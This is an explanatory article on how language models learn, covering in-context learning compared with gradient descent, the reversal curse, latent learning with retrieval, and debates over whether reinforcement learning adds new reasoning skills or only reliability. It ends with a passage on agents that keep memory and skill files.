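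Later work showed that transformers can learn this procedure by themselves. Lin and Lee summarize proofs by several groups that, under certain conditions, transformers trained on noisy linear problems learn to perform gradient descent. Damai Dai and colleagues reported that examples in the prompt change a pretrained language model's activations in ways that resemble the effects of fine-tuning on the same examples.

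The evidence from pretrained models is much weaker than the evidence from these constructions. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi found that examples in the prompt changed the predictions of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, in different ways from gradient descent on the same examples. They also pointed out that a gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, while the order of examples in a prompt can affect a language model's answers. The objection about order is weaker for long prompts, since de Wynter found that shuffling the examples made only a small difference.

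Gilad Deutch and colleagues tested the reported resemblance between learning from a prompt and gradient descent. They found that untrained networks scored about as high as pretrained ones on the similarity measures, even though these untrained networks cannot learn from examples in a prompt. To show that a pretrained model carries out gradient descent on its prompt, researchers therefore need to find a resemblance well above that of an untrained network.

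## What is learned in weights and what is available in context

A language model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may fail to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" The same model answers correctly if the sentence is in its context. Lukas Berglund and colleagues called this failure the *reversal curse*. It rarely appears with famous facts, because web pages usually state them in both directions. Researchers therefore test for it with invented facts.

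The way language models are trained probably explains this. When a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle", gradient descent raises the probability of "Aristotle" after "Plato taught". It doesn't raise the probability of "Plato" after "Aristotle's teacher was", because the model never has to predict that. When the sentence is in the context, the network can find "Plato" by comparing the question with the earlier words, and the order of the names matters much less.

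### The same facts in training and in the prompt

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of giving a model new facts. The researchers either trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash further on a set of documents (*fine-tuning*) or put the documents in its prompt. They checked to which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability. All the facts were invented, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

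| Facts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities, with the name before the description | Pick the name that fits a description | Near zero after fine-tuning, nearly perfect in context |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Choose whether glon are "less" or "more" dangerous than femp | Context better, but by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Pick the conclusion from six candidates | Fine-tuning above chance, context much better |
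| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories with nonsense names | Reversals, two-step deductions and other inferences | Fine-tuning above chance on reversals, context better on most tests |

The celebrity result is odd because the fine-tuned model scored much worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four names. It always preferred names it had learned to produce after a description, whichever description it was reading. Its score therefore reflects this strong preference and does not show how much the model had retained about the right person.

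The advantage of context also had exceptions. The articles described real categories with the words replaced, so that "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". The fine-tuned model reversed some of these facts correctly, perhaps because it could infer the answer from other facts. A model that has learned that birds include eagles, and that eagles have wings, can guess from their wings that eagles are birds, without reversing the first fact. When the articles stated only which larger group a category belonged to, and the model was tested on what else followed from that, context helped very little.

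Performance in context also fell considerably when the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names. A smaller version of Gemini did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some tests, including the two-step deductions. With the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model handled longer prompts poorly. The benefit of context therefore depends on how capable the model is and whether it can handle the prompt.

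Fine-tuning improved a great deal when the researchers had a model read the documents in context, write out reversals and deductions, and add these to the training data. It then often did better than putting the documents in context. Everything the model added followed from the original documents, so a model fine-tuned on those documents alone had lacked the inferences, not information about the invented world. The inferences had to be computed before training.

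### Rats that learned a maze without a reward

*Latent learning* is learning something that has no use at the time but may have one later. The psychologist H. C. Blodgett introduced the idea in 1929, and Edward Tolman developed it in a 1948 paper. Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time. Another found none for the first six days and kept taking many wrong turns. Soon after first finding food on the seventh day, these rats made about as few errors as the first group. They must have been learning the layout on the days without food.

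*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the maze experiment with rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water they came across, but when they returned hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place. The researchers argue that neural networks trained by gradient descent mostly lack this ability. They learn what their current task requires, and the reversal failure is one result.

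They also draw on *complementary learning systems*, a theory that James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores individual episodes quickly, while the cortex protects older knowledge by learning general patterns slowly from many experiences.

If the network with two weights first learns 2 + 3 = 5 and then trains only on 1 + 0 = 1 until it gets that right, its answer for 2 + 3 drifts to 5.23. If the two sums alternate, it gets both right. The hippocampus is thought to allow this kind of mixing by replaying old episodes to the cortex among newer ones.

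Lampinen (2026) points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that large networks suffer much less from this interference than small ones, which weakens the original reason for having two memories. *Latent learning* proposes another reason: a stored episode remains available for purposes that did not matter when it happened. The evidence from animals is mixed, since damage to the hippocampus impaired latent learning in some experiments but not others.

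### Putting training documents back into the context

To test this idea, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on data containing information that could be used in a way the training never required. In the clearest task, the model learned 4,096 *codebooks*, each of which assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's pairs, some showed a message with its encoded version, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers kept some symbols out of every message. The list might show that K becomes 17, but the model never had to encode a K with that codebook.

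After training, the model could recite the whole list, including the entry for K. It could encode K when the list was in its context, and it could encode new messages made up of the other symbols without the list. But it scored close to zero when it had to combine these abilities to encode K without the list.

Another task used 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented things. The model saw 19,800 of the facts in both directions and the other 200 in only one. Despite the 19,800 examples of reversal, it failed to reverse nearly all of the 200.

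The researchers then trained models that received a few earlier training documents along with each example, at least one of them relevant. They call this *oracle retrieval* because the model gets the right document without having to search for it. The models also received a relevant document in the tests, usually mixed with irrelevant ones, and now did very well on both the unused codebook entries and the missing reversals. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did training the ordinary model on more text at each step.

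The gains were smaller in more complicated settings. In one, a larger version of the nonsense categories, even the model without retrieval did fairly well when the training data contained strong hints, since it is easy to guess that eagles have wings if all other birds do. Removing those hints made the advantage of retrieval clearer, but still modest.

Another experiment used simulated mazes, each with 20 objects. During training, the agent had 15 of them as goals and only walked past the other five, as the rats had walked past the food. Retrieving earlier trips through the same maze made the agent significantly better at reaching those five objects, though it still often failed.

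Retrieval also helps little, even with a perfect search, if the model has not learned to use its context. In the experiment on reversals, one training document in eight contained a fact in both directions, so the model could learn to work out one direction from the other within its context. Without these documents, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals right. In the codebook experiment, leaving out comparable documents reduced its score on the unused entries to about 6%.

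Retrieval can therefore widen generalization. The sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" does not state the answer in the form the question needs, so a system that finds it and answers "Plato" has both retrieved and inferred. It can do this for questions that nobody thought of during training. This ability depends on both the stored documents and what the model gained from practice, which is in its weights. Deleting the documents would remove the ability, and removing the practice would have nearly the same effect. A reset test that deletes only the documents could therefore be misread as showing that they contained the whole ability.

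In these experiments the researchers supplied the right document, but a real system has to find it. A search for "Aristotle" would find the sentence about Plato, but many useful documents share no obvious words with the question.

Gradient descent also sometimes achieves this kind of learning without help. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on separate documents stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The model could then reply in German when prompted to answer as Latent's AI. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues respond that a chain of associations might be enough to produce this answer, and that success rates in such studies are usually low.

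### Two ways around the reversal failure

Some training methods make the reversal failure much less common. In *masked language modelling*, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Another method gives an ordinary language model a sentence with blanks, followed by the complete sentence, which it learns to predict. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested both on facts that the models had seen in only one direction:

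| Facts | Ordinary training | Hidden words | Blanks, then the full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented relations | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

When the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, every score fell to zero. In the example with Plato, hiding the first name makes the model predict "Plato" from "taught Aristotle", and the reverse question requires the same prediction with different wording. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training directly on the reverse direction.

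Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a single representation that would serve both directions. The activations from which a model completes a fact were far from those from which it completes the reversed version. They also trained a probe to recognize the step from a fact to its reverse. With one method, the probe could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact, and with the other, from a step to another fact about the same subject. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

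This evidence is suggestive but limited. The probe could find only simple, linear relationships, as the researchers acknowledge. We would also expect some distance, because the activations came from the point where the model gives its answer, and the two directions have different answers. A stronger test would edit the fact in one direction and check whether the answer changes in the other, similar to how Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the Othello board.

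Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught a model to reason about its stored facts before answering, without changing those facts. They first fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts. They then trained it on examples of useful reasoning, such as recalling related facts and checking a guess, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

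On two-step deductions, the model then did about as well as it did with the entire dataset in its context. The skill also carried over to a second dataset, which the researchers had used only to teach the model facts. Adding ready-made inferences to the training data did not help with facts that those inferences did not cover.

The model still could not reverse a fact directly. To find Aristotle's teacher, such a model has to list several philosophers and recall whom each one taught, which is the direction it learned. This got the model well above chance on the celebrities, but its checks were unreliable and it did far worse than when the facts were in context. When reasoning helps, it seems to do so by copying facts from the weights into the context, where the model can combine them more freely.

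### Whether context can carry a whole new subject

These experiments involve single facts and short deductions. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that context cannot replace changes to the weights when a system has to learn something much deeper.

Byrnes considers a program that learns an Atari game from scratch by changing its weights over a million rounds. Suppose developers train a transformer on a record of the program's moves as it improves, then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep improving as the program would, the transformer would have to reproduce, in its activations alone, the effect of a vast number of weight changes that build on one another. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the program's learning procedure and run it. Byrnes thinks no real transformer could, and that the only practical way to find out where millions of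 learning steps lead is to carry them out. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues.

Michael Laskin and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers trained on such records keep learning with fixed weights. Byrnes suspects that these transformers only pick up strategies that appear in the records. One could test this by training a transformer on records that stop before the program has finished improving. If the transformer then improved beyond anything in those records, it would have learned how to learn.

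Byrnes also offers a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. In it, developers remove everything related to the subject from a model's training text, then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further. Almost every sentence in such a book explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of others. A student who spends months on the book changes her brain as she goes, so a page that made no sense in the first week makes sense later, whereas the model reads every page with the same weights.

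Critics replied that a model can write notes and reason at length, and that its cached activations can partly substitute for changed weights. While reading a good explanation of matrices, it could build a rich representation of the concept and use it whenever matrices came up again. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations suited to itself and to notice when it had not understood something. Lampinen's essay mentions research that gives this some support by showing that compressed caches from different collections of documents could sometimes be combined.

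Byrnes's answer concerns *serial depth*, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Within a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. When processing the current word, the fourth layer cannot use what the seventh layer computed about a previous word, even if that result is in the cache. Suppose a network has 60 layers and needs ten of them to derive each new concept from its definition. It can build a chain of at most six concepts, each depending on the one before. Understanding eigenvectors may take more than six.

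Writing something down gets around this limit, because the next pass through the network starts with the new words in its first layer. The critics rely on this, but only the words reach that layer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations that produced it consist of thousands of numbers. Byrnes adds that the notes only make the textbook longer. If a note explains eigenvectors in terms of matrices, the network has to work out again what a matrix is each time it reads the note.

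A small example shows where this argument is strong and where it is weaker. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying it by a vector means multiplying each row by the vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A nonzero vector is an eigenvector of the matrix if the result is a multiple of the original vector. Suppose the matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the vector is (1, 1). The first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The result, (3, 3), is three times the original, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. A model could get this far by looking up one definition at a time and writing down each result, without ever needing the whole chain of concepts in a single pass.

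Byrnes would probably not count this as understanding, and has said that a model can in principle follow any written procedure without knowing its purpose. The prediction concerns questions for which the book gives no procedure. Answering them requires seeing which idea might help, which is harder to break into small steps. The main disagreement is over whether a model could write an explanation good enough for a single pass to recover most of a concept from it and write down a useful next step. Byrnes thinks no such explanation exists. One of the critics thought it plausible that models of the near future could write one, and added that AI systems might be able to automate AI research without learning anything as deep as linear algebra from context.

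The experiments on reversals also complicate Byrnes's position. They show that changing the weights is not enough, since a model fine-tuned on a document often makes poorer use of it than a model that has the document in its context. Byrnes is thinking of learners that run for millions of steps, whereas Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 1,000 steps. But a fair test of the textbook case would need to include a model fine-tuned on the textbooks, and it is not obvious whether that model would do better than one with the textbooks in its context.

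Notes, retrieved documents and caches each help, but no context can hold an unlimited number of them. Lampinen's essay leaves open whether combining them with methods that write context into weights will be enough, or whether developers will have to give up the sharp division between context and weights. The brain has no such sharp division. Connections between its neurons change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime.

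### A model that left school after Grade 5

Byrnes wrote that nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) later did something similar with school mathematics in *LittleLearner*. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages to keep only what American children learn up to Grade 5, at about age 11, and trained a model with 5 billion weights on the remaining 88 billion tokens. A search for 126 more advanced terms found matches in only 0.09% of the passages. The model's answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, was that it is "a cat with two faces".

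The researchers tested the model on mathematics problems from different grades. For each type of problem, they put three examples with handwritten solutions in the model's context. The model's answers became shorter and more like the examples. Its accuracy rose modestly on problems up to Grade 5 and not at all on harder ones. Giving it written explanations instead of examples changed neither its answers nor its accuracy.

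Byrnes would predict this result, but the model may simply have been bad at using explanations, like the retrieval models that had never practised using their context. The explanations had no effect even on problems within its own grade level. The researchers note that learning from context may be weaker in a model of this size than in the largest ones. The model also had only three worked examples to learn from, which is much less than a textbook contains.

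One could separate the two reasons by first checking that the model can learn something new but simple from its context, such as an invented codebook, and then asking it questions that depend on longer and longer chains of new concepts. If its accuracy fell as the chains grew, however much reasoning it wrote out, that would support Byrnes's argument about depth. If writing out more reasoning kept its accuracy from falling, that would favor the critics. The test needs a stronger model that still hasn't been trained on the subject. A sufficiently capable model whose training text ends in 1913 could be used, with a quantum mechanics textbook in its context.

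## Whether a skill came from pretraining or from later training

A skill stored in a model's weights may come from pretraining or from post-training. Disputes over which one are mostly about reinforcement learning, which can raise scores a great deal. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised a model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 34.5% to 74.4%. Restoring the weights from before reinforcement learning, as in a reset test, would remove this gain, but it would not show whether the model had learned to solve new problems or had become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

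These studies use problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes all its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

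### Counting successes over many attempts

The standard test is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. Making exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number *n*, count the *c* successes, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures. Its pass@3 on that problem is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A model's score is its average pass@*k* over all problems.

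Suppose a test has three problems, which a base model solves in 20%, 2% and 0% of its attempts. Training might turn it into any of the other models in this table (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Success rate on each problem | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20%, 2%, 0% | 7% | 42% | 66% |
| More reliable | 80%, 10%, 0% | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| Narrower | 90%, 0%, 0% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
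| Wider | 80%, 5%, 5% | 30% | 71% | 100% |

With one attempt per problem, the three trained models perform equally well. With 256 attempts, the base model catches up with the more reliable model, which suggests that training only made existing successes more frequent. The base model overtakes the narrower model, which can no longer solve one of the problems. It stays behind the wider model, which suggests that training added something.

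These conclusions hold only for the number of attempts tested. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve almost any problem. A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate as high as 2%.

Lucky guesses can make a base model look better than it is when *k* is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model produced at least one for five of the six problems the researchers could judge. Guessing matters much less with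 code, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

A bad prompt has the opposite effect. Base models have not learned to follow instructions, and may give a right answer in a form that the checking program rejects. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) describes seven kinds of checking error, such as rejecting "5, 3, 4" when the stored answer is "3, 4, 5", or rejecting a correct number because the word "Answer:" is missing. If training teaches a model the expected format, it can look as though the model has learned new mathematics.

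Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, so that the models could not learn from the prompt, and their replies were often badly formatted. Part of the rise from 34.5% to 74.4% may therefore come from better formatting. But formatting can't explain why base models catch up at large *k*, since poor formatting lowers their scores there too.

### Base models that catch up

With 256 attempts per problem, the same base model solved 96.2% of the 500 problems and the trained model 97.2%. Yue and colleagues found similar results for mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Trained models led when given few attempts, but base models usually caught up or overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

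The researchers also followed one model with 7 billion weights through training on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Practised, pass@1 | Practised, pass@256 | New, pass@1 | New, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

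During training, accuracy on the first attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) slowly fell. After step 150, first-attempt accuracy rose by another 16 points on the practised problems but only 3 on the new ones, so the later improvement was probably in large part memorization. Five other training methods left pass@256 on the new problems between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to where it started. The fall in pass@256 therefore depends on the method and the amount of training, but none of the methods raised it by much.

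Lists of solved problems are more informative than averages, because after training a model can solve some new problems but fail others it used to solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues suggest that this happens because the pretrained model generates the attempts. There are far more possible texts than possible moves in a game of Go, and an attempt that differs greatly from what the model usually writes is usually nonsense and gets no reward. Training can therefore reward only solutions that the model already produces sometimes.

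Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports the same pattern in a model with 14 billion weights. First-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The test had only 30 problems, so this fall means the model solved 19 instead of 20. The loss could easily be chance, because a model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time. The result is better evidence against a large expansion in what the model can solve, since the ten problems that the base model had failed all stayed unsolved. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result.

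Verma also found that the training had mainly changed token probabilities where the base model's predictions were uncertain, and that 5% of the tokens accounted for half the total change. This fits the view that training makes the model favor one of several options that were already likely. But the result doesn't rule out new skills, because a new method could also consist of familiar steps chosen differently.

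### Problems the starting model never solved

Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning does widen a model's range if training goes on long enough. Their method uses many more training steps, a broad mix of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model that keeps training from drifting too far. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), this method expanded what the model could do on puzzles about shapes made of letters, where the starting model performed poorly.

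Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested two released versions of the ProRL model on 115 mathematics problems that its starting model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. With the same number of attempts, the two versions solved 9 and 11 of them. This gain is small, and some of it may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of missing it in 1,024 attempts, and a 64% chance of solving it in the next 1,024 without any training. A second run of the starting model on the same problems is needed to estimate how much of the gain is luck. Because the test used only mathematics problems, it provides little evidence about ProRL's gains on puzzles.

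The same tests show that models can learn to solve such problems. Two models trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called *distillation*, solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base models had failed. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation raised scores at every *k*. The stronger model's solutions contain methods the weaker model might never have produced alone. This may also explain why *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256, since its procedure gives the model a teacher's guidance on hard problems before reinforcement learning.

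The length of training alone does not determine whether later training adds skills. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly cancelled the gain. In the model that Yue and colleagues followed, the range was still narrowing after 450 steps.

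The clearest case of a new ability comes from Sun and colleagues, who used puzzles based on the 2010 computer game Manufactoria. In the game, robots carry strips of coloured tape, and the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects each robot based on its tape. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories, so the model cannot have seen solutions in that language during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

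One experiment started with a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 that had already learned to follow instructions. The model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If its average success rate had been even 1 in 4,000, the chance of 12,800 failures in a row would have been about 4%. Training on 742 other puzzles with the usual reward of 1 or 0 achieved nothing, because every attempt earned 0.

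The researchers then gave partial credit for about 100 steps, with a reward equal to the share of tests that a factory passed. Complete solutions remained below 1%, but the model now produced a few that it could learn from. After the researchers switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, the rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose sharply. The final model solved all the test puzzles.

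This is much more than a slight improvement in something the model could already do. Still, its pretraining had probably covered the underlying idea of tracking how much of the sequence has appeared so far, since this is standard in computer science. The model had to learn how to do this with the few parts available. Partial credit also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution.

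Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, met the same obstacle with a simpler task. Their model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its ten branches, each ten points long. It never succeeded, and three methods designed for rare rewards did not help. Two of these methods reward intermediate steps, but only if the model sometimes reaches the goal from them, which it never did. In the factory puzzles, by contrast, an attempt could pass some tests even if no attempt was completely right.

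The model learned to solve the large networks when half of its training problems were easier ones, with five branches of five points each. The easier problems had to require the same method as the hard ones. Practice on networks with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then give an answer. Practice on branches of only two points also failed, because the model could look up the answer without searching.

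### Putting two known skills together

A model may fail at a task even though it can do each part. For example, let F move the first digit of a number to the end, and let G add 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 50724 gives 07245 and then 37245. Applying them in the other order gives 07248, so a model has to know F and G and also keep track of the order and the intermediate result.

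Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate operations on strings of text and then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine them. The model could then perform combinations that were not in its training, including chains longer than any it was trained on. The ability to combine operations also transferred to a different task, provided the model could already perform that task's separate operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

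Other studies disagree about how easily this happens:

- In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the models could do each part.
- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on pairs of mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but could rarely solve problems that needed both.
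- Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on features such as moving walls and gravity separately, a model got 60–70% of several new combinations right, compared with almost none before. They suggest that pieces of code are easier to join than steps in a mathematical argument.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested whether a model must have both skills first in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (December 2025). They invented 20,000 biographies, half for the model to learn during training and half to appear in its context. A typical question asks for the job of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The context names the editor, while the partner and the partner's job are in the weights, so the model has to combine the two sources.

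One model, fine-tuned directly on such mixed questions, got 90% right when the chain of relations was familiar, but only 18% when the chain included a relation that had never appeared in its training questions. A second model, which had practised recalling facts and reading them from context but never both in one question, scored 35% and 24% on the same two kinds of question. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions then nearly doubled the second model's scores. Models that had practised only one of the two skills did not generalize well after the same reinforcement learning. Nor did models fine-tuned on a small share of the mixed questions, even though their scores beforehand had been similar to the second model's.

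The researchers compared pass@*k* up to 512 attempts. Reinforcement learning gave the model with separate skills a lead that held through all 512, but the lead it gave the model fine-tuned on mixed questions was gone by about 32. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new combinations if the separate skills are present and otherwise only makes existing successes more likely. The claim that it creates new combinations is slightly too strong, because the model with separate skills could already answer a quarter to a third of the mixed questions. Reinforcement learning greatly extended this existing ability to combine skills.

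### Predicting what training will add

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tries to predict the effect of reinforcement learning from two measurements of the starting model: how often it produces a complete solution, and how well it performs each step separately. If both are high, training should make the model more reliable. If the model can do the steps but not the whole solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs other training first.

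Qu tested this on three small models with F and G, using chains of two to four operations that included both. The table gives first-attempt accuracy before and after the same reinforcement learning:

| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 examples of chains | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
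| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 examples of chains | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 examples of chains | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Knowing both operations was not enough for reinforcement learning to succeed with two of the three models. Gemma was the exception because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to reward. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved none of the test problems.

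The results for the models that learned F and then saw 300 chains are harder to explain. These models still failed almost completely when asked to apply G alone, yet they used it correctly inside some chains, and reinforcement learning improved them considerably. A model can therefore have a skill that doesn't show up when the skill is tested separately, which also complicates the claim that a model must learn the separate skills first. Qu acknowledges that measuring the separate steps has not yet been shown to improve on predictions based on complete solutions alone.

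Qu argues that the two sides studied models that differed in how well they could do the task before training, and this explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly used problems that the base model could solve within a few hundred attempts, which left training little to add except reliability. In the factory puzzles, the model had no successes at first, but once partial credit had produced some, training took it far beyond what it could do before. The contradiction between Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* could have the same cause if Yuan and colleagues' models sometimes combined two operations correctly before training and those in *Select and Improve* never did, but someone would have to measure this to be sure.

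The rest of the disagreement is partly about what counts as a new skill. In these experiments, pretraining or fine-tuning supplied the simple steps, and reinforcement learning taught the model to combine them reliably. One could call that a new skill, just as a child who can add single digits learns something new by learning to carry. But no model that had learned only F learned G from rewards. The model that could simulate bouncing balls also still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball's path repeats forever.

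These results do not show how much of the largest commercial models' skill comes from reinforcement learning. The experiments used models with about 1 to 32 billion weights, often trained for only a few hundred steps. Outsiders can rarely repeat the comparison on the largest models because developers seldom release the base versions.

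## Systems that go on changing after release

The weights of a released model usually stay fixed, but the system around the model may keep changing. It can fetch documents, write notes, load extra weights or train part of itself on what it reads. The table starts with the designs that change the system least.

| Design | What changes | What is left after the session | What a reset removes |
|---|---|---|---|
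| Fetched documents | The context | The document store | Answers that depend on the deleted documents |
| Notes and skill files | Files outside the network | The files | Whatever the agent can do only with the files |
| Weights generated from a document | A small adapter | The adapter, if someone saves it | What the adapter added, and nothing else |
| Test-time training | The weights of a memory inside the network | Usually nothing | What the memory took from the current input |
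| Layers that update at different speeds | Several sets of weights, each on its own schedule | The slower layers, in some versions | Only what the reset layers hold |

### Fetched documents

Retrieval-augmented generation adds search results to the context, but the model is unchanged after the conversation ends. Chatbots that remember their users can work this way too. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the news site Transformer, explains that Claude keeps information from chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would a web link or an attached file.

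Retrieval is well suited to exact details. In November 2026 Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that trains new facts into a model's weights. The researchers invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, so that they could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Another language model turned the events into news articles, questions and sample answers for training. Llama 3.1 then answered 73.7% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63.3% when trained with one of the best other methods. But the updated models sometimes got exact numbers wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database worked better.

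### Whether agents learn from their notes or repeat them

An agent that writes notes decides what to keep. Many agents now keep *skill files*, which are written procedures, sometimes with scripts attached, that the agent loads when they seem relevant to a task. After an attempt, a model reads a record of what the agent did and how it went, then writes a new file, revises an old one or leaves the files alone, all without any change to the weights.

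*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such files help with new tasks or only with the ones they came from. It has 180 tasks in 30 families, and the six tasks in a family share an underlying procedure. The agent learns from three of them. The researchers then freeze its files and give it the other three. One new task is a broader request that doesn't make the need for the skill obvious, one has a tempting shortcut that passes only shallow checks, and one requires several skills together. The agent also repeats the first three tasks with the finished files.

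The researchers ran ten combinations of model and agent software. In one condition the agents had no memory, in another they wrote skill files after the first task and after later failures, and in a third they received condensed records of their earlier attempts at tasks from the same family. These are the average success rates:

| Memory | The three learning tasks | The three new tasks |
|---|---|---|
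| None | 40.1% | 34.7% |
| Skill files the agent wrote | 44.1% on repeating them | 32.1% |
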